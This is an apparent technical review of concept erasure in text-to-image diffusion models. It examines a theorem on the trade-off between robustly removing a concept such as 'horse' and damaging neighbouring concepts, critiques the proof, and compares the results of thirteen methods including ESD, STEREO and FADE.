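$$\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(\text{horse})-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(\text{replacement})\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(\text{neutral})-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(\text{neutral})\|^2.$$

The replacement for the erased concept is often an empty prompt. One loss term trains the model to respond to "horse" as if the user had typed nothing, and another keeps its response to a neutral prompt the same. Neither term preserves the model's ability to draw donkeys or covers prompts that imply a horse without naming one.

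### Leaks and damaged neighbours

After horses have been erased from a model, a prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack" can still produce one. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports this for ESD, a method that fine-tunes the model roughly as described above. Another method, STEREO, searches for artificial words that make the erased concept reappear, then suppresses everything those words have in common. It stopped horses from reappearing in most cases, but the model's images of donkeys were visibly worse.

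Other studies find the same damage to concepts close to the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a method called Receler removed "cat" from a generator. A classifier then recognised 12% of lynx pictures, down from 94%, and 27% of tiger pictures, down from 100%, but it still recognised 100% of house pictures. With a gentler method, UCE, it recognised 69% of lynx pictures, but the model still drew cats 47% of the time.

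Bui and colleagues erased 25 concepts one at a time and measured the effect of each erasure on the other 24. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, harmed other dogs much more than vehicles or buildings. In classifiers, too, forgetting does more harm to examples similar to the forgotten ones. Unrelated concepts can also be fragile. The oboe and the bell cote (a small bell shelter on a roof), which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time, got worse whichever concept was erased.

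### Overlapping regions

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* attributes leaks and damaged neighbours to the same cause, overlap inside the network. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the output of one cross-attention layer for prompt $p$, averaged over the picture, at one step of the process. The horse's activation region $R_u$ is the set of all such outputs from prompts whose pictures contain a horse. Adding every point within a distance $\rho$ gives a thickened region $R_u^{(\rho)}$. The overlap coefficient is the share of its volume that other concepts' thickened regions also cover:

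$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\operatorname{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}.$$

Erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if the edited model draws a horse with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, including those about jockeys. The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves $\Phi(p)$ on average over prompts for all other concepts, with each concept counted equally. The paper's main theorem is

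$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a horse can change as the activation moves.

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the paper's main test model, the estimated overlap is 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". If the owner accepts a 5% chance of a leak, the error must be at least $0.81\times0.95/L\approx0.77/L$ for "horse" and $0.27\times0.95/L\approx0.26/L$ for "castle". The minimum disturbance to other concepts should therefore be three times as large when erasing horses as when erasing castles. If the overlap is above zero, no edit can reduce both the chance of a leak and the error to zero.

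### The proof step by step

The proof uses three assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** if two activations are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities of drawing a horse differ by at most $Ld$. This must hold between prompts and between the original and edited models.
- **Minimum displacement:** robust erasure moves every activation in the horse's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.
- **Regularity:** at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap.

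If the original model always draws a horse for some prompt, erasure lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, a drop of at least $1-\varepsilon$. By smoothness, the activation has moved at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, so $\Delta$ can be at least that large.

By regularity, at least a share $\kappa$ of the other prompts lie inside the horse's thickened region. The paper extends the minimum displacement to that whole region "by continuity", so these prompts also move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Even if the remaining prompts stay still, the average movement is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$, which is the bound.

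The researchers checked smoothness on hundreds of pairs of prompts, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion" or "castle", and no pair required $L$ to exceed 0.174. But they checked only the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

### From a share of volume to an average over prompts

The regularity assumption equates two different shares. $\kappa$ is the share of the horse's region that other concepts cover, but $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for the other concepts. Most of those prompts are unrelated to horses.

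The paper's main experiments use 65 concepts, so erasing "horse" leaves 64. Seven of these count as neighbours, and according to the paper, overlap with the other 57 is negligible. Even if every prompt for a neighbour fell in the overlap, the overlap would contain 7/64 of the prompts, or 11%, instead of the 81% that regularity requires. The proof would then guarantee an error of at most about $0.10/L$. For "castle", which has six neighbours, the figure is at most about $0.09/L$, so the threefold difference between horse and castle no longer follows.

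Averaging over neighbours alone would not fully fix the argument, because the average would require the share of donkey prompts that lie near horse prompts, while $\kappa$ measures the share of the horse's region that lies near other concepts.

### Treating overlapping prompts differently

The continuity step is a more serious problem because nearby prompts need not move together. Suppose activations are single numbers. The horse prompt has activation 0 and always produces a horse, and the donkey prompt has activation 0.5 and always produces a donkey. With $\rho=0.5$, the horse's thickened region runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the donkey's from 0 to 1, so $\kappa=0.5$.

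If we now edit the model so that the horse prompt has activation 0.5 and produces a donkey, no prompt produces a horse any more, so $\varepsilon=0$. The donkey prompt has not moved, so the average displacement is zero. Smoothness holds with $L=2$, the horse prompt has moved by the required 0.5, and the donkey prompt lies in the overlap. All three assumptions hold, but the theorem implies an error of at least 0.25.

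An edit that removes horses can leave the donkey prompt's activations unchanged because that prompt never produced a horse. The theorem must therefore also assume that an edit moves all activations in the thickened region, whichever prompt they come from.

A real edit can avoid this by using information outside the measured layer. The word "donkey" reaches many cross-attention layers, and skip connections carry features from early layers directly to late ones. Averaging over the picture also discards each feature's location. The paper allows for skip connections by treating $L$ as a property of the whole network. That addresses how activations relate to pictures, but an edit can still use other information to decide which activations to move.

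Even a correct lower bound on movement would not give a lower bound on damage. Smoothness sets only an upper limit on how much a given movement can change the picture, and the movement may change nothing that matters for drawing donkeys.

The bound describes simple edits better. Suppose a method edits the cross-attention weights by adding a matrix that responds only to one direction, the text features of "horse". The matrix's effect on "donkey" is proportional to the dot product of the two words' features, much as leverage spreads an error in linear models. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* argues that such linear changes may fail to preserve other concepts, so it adds nonlinear gates.

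*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for a similar limit, on the grounds that erasing a concept from a model with limited capacity requires changing weights that other prompts also use. But other weights can compensate, so sharing a weight doesn't by itself determine how much another picture changes.

### Estimating the overlap

Nobody can measure $\kappa$ directly. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 21,000, so a few dozen samples are almost useless for estimating volume.

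*You Can't Have It Both Ways* therefore measures overlap by counting samples instead. The researchers ran the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. They then counted the share of horse activations that were at least as close to some activation from a neighbouring concept as the median distance between pairs of horse activations. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse activations, donkeys 41%, and all seven neighbours together 81%.

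With 50 samples, the standard error is about 5 or 6 percentage points, so the difference between horse and castle is clear, but the order of the four animals, from 0.77 for cats to 0.89 for dogs, is uncertain.

The estimate also depends on the layer and step at which the researchers measure it. Halfway through the 50 steps, the castle's overlap is 0.27 in the chosen layer but ranges from 0 to 0.39 in five others. At step 10, it is 0.77 in the chosen layer, almost the same as the horse's 0.80. The ranking of the concepts is more stable than the values, but the threefold difference in the bound depends on the values.

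The paper reports that the castle's overlap stays at 0.27 even when a stricter rule leaves only one neighbour. But it also reports that each neighbour covers only 5 to 12% of the castle's samples, so the overlap estimate with one neighbour could be no higher than 0.12.

### Thirteen methods

The researchers used thirteen methods to erase "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Some prompts named the concept, and others only used words that often accompany it in captions, such as "saddle" and "racetrack". A classifier then gave each picture one of 65 labels.

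The table gives averages over the five concepts. Preservation is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts as a percentage of its accuracy with the original model.

| Method | Erased when named | Returned when implied | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 58.7% | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 | 98.7 |
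| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(The paper's summary gives 99.8% for STEREO's erasure, but its results for the five concepts average 98.5%.)

No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80 on preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which changes the prompt's features while the model runs, kept neighbours largely intact, but the erased concept returned in about a quarter of indirect tests. STEREO erased the target concept almost fully but ruined most neighbours. It also harmed unrelated concepts, whose preservation score fell to 27 when the target was "horse".

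Three methods designed to protect other concepts did better than STEREO but did not reach both levels. TRUST, which fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target, scored 94.2% on erasure and 76.4 on preservation. Concept Pinpoint Eraser scored 99.6% and 71.9, and SAFREE, which filters the prompt's features, scored 91.4% and 64.7.

Some individual concepts could be removed with little harm to related ones. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model to resist adversarial prompts, erased "castle" completely when prompts named it, and the castle returned in only 1% of indirect tests. AdvUnlearn scored 83.1 for preserving neighbouring concepts, while STEREO scored 31.96 when erasing the same concept, so most of STEREO's damage there was avoidable.

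### When the neighbours belong to the concept

STEREO's preservation fell steadily as the estimated overlap rose, as the theorem predicts. But the kind of neighbour changed too.

| Erased concept | Estimated overlap | Neighbours that are examples of it | STEREO's neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 or 1 of 6 | 31.96 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.71 |
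| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.81 |

The five neighbours of "dog" are puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. A model that cannot draw dogs should not draw any of these, so STEREO's score of 1.81 may reflect thorough erasure more than damage to other concepts. The classifier obscures this because it treats "dog" and "Labrador" as alternatives, so if the model draws a Labrador when asked for a dog, the test counts the dog as erased.

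In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) score such cases the opposite way. After erasing "vehicle", they count every car the model draws as a failure. For most of the 11 broad categories they erased, prompts for members of the category still worked more than 80% of the time. An owner has to decide which concepts the request covers before anyone can judge whether a method removes too little or too much.

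*You Can't Have It Both Ways* also includes five additional concepts that allow a fairer comparison, because nearly all their neighbours are examples of the concept, such as cobras for "snake" and sedans for "car". As the overlap rose from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. The methods also erased the concepts to different degrees, with ESD, for instance, erasing 98% of snakes but 40% of trees. Overlap may still matter, but these results suggest that its effect is weaker than the fall from 31.96 to 1.81 implies.

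Collateral damage is clearest when it affects related concepts outside the erased one, such as donkeys when horses are removed or lynxes when domestic cats are removed.

### Testing the bound in its own units

The researchers also measured how far each edit moved activations for neighbouring concepts. With STEREO, the average distance was 76 for "castle" and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. Solving the bound for $L$ gave 0.0032 to 0.0035 for all five concepts, as if STEREO were operating exactly at the theoretical limit. For other methods, $L$ varied by 24 to 57%.

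However, they measured the movement in a later layer than the overlap, and the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. In the later layer, the estimated overlap is 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat". With those values, $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, so the close agreement disappears. The test also averages over neighbours only, while $\gamma$ averages over every other concept.

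### Newer generators

The researchers repeated part of the test on SDXL, a later model with similar cross-attention layers, using ESD to erase three concepts. Neighbour preservation was 90.9 for "cat" (overlap 0.65), 85.0 for "castle" (0.72) and 77.1 for "dog" (0.92). Preservation fell as overlap rose, as predicted, but the test covered only one method and three concepts. The overlap for "castle" was also far higher than in the older model, so an owner would have to estimate overlap again for each generator.

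In FLUX, text and picture features pass through the same attention layers, so the original measurement does not apply. A substitute gave overlaps near 1 even for concepts as different as aeroplanes and teapots, so it cannot be used to test the theorem. ESD still damaged mainly neighbouring concepts, whose preservation fell to between 35.6 and 40.5, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95.

T5, one of FLUX's text encoders, lies outside the measured layer. The same sampling method showed no overlap there between any of the five concepts and their neighbours. The text features could therefore be used to distinguish the concepts, but ESD did not protect the neighbours. It changed attention weights throughout the network, which may have affected features that the concepts shared in later layers.

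### Choosing what to change

Gates are one way to treat similar prompts differently. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a gate that switches on only for the target concept and changes only the part of the picture where that concept appears. When the target is horses, a donkey beside a horse could stay unchanged.

*DSS* (2026) finds that gates driven by text features can react to sensitive words even when the picture does not contain the concept. Features from the middle of the network match the picture better. For the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack", these features might reveal a horse that the prompt does not name, but horse and donkey also overlap in them. Combining them with text features might help, though *DSS* does not test this for similar animals.

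The choice of replacement also affects how much erasing a concept harms others. Bui and colleagues found that replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", another breed, did less harm than replacing it with an empty prompt. Close but distinct replacements worked best in all five groups they tested. Synonyms did even less harm but failed to erase the concept. The advantage of close replacements fits the one-dimensional example above, in which the horse prompt moves only as far as the donkey.

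*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a method that directly protects the target concept's neighbours. FADE generates pictures of many concepts and selects as neighbours the concepts whose average features are closest to the target's. It then trains a small set of added weights to move the noise prediction for the target away from its original value and close to the prediction for a neutral concept, while keeping the predictions for neighbours unchanged.

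When nine breeds of dog, kinds of flower and species of bird were erased one at a time, FADE removed at least 99.6% of each target and kept accuracy on its five nearest neighbours between 90% and 97%. For the Welsh springer spaniel, neighbour accuracy was 93%, compared with 20% for ESD and 2% for Receler. These neighbours are other breeds, so preserving them does not conflict with erasing the target.

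FADE was not among the thirteen methods in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, and its results challenge the idea that close neighbours of an erased concept must visibly degrade. The bound concerns activations and requires erasure for every possible prompt, so these results do not refute it. The test also favours FADE, which is trained to protect the nearest neighbours. When 40 people judged the pictures, FADE's combined score for erasure and preservation was 59, compared with 95 to 99 when the classifier judged them. That was still the highest human-judged score, and the next method scored 49.

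Removing several related concepts at once can bring back the conflict between erasing and preserving. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compares a method called CARE with an earlier one, AdaVD. When erasing only Snoopy, CARE made Snoopy harder to recognise than AdaVD did and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu less. When erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again preserved the other characters better, but it left Mickey easier to recognise than AdaVD did.
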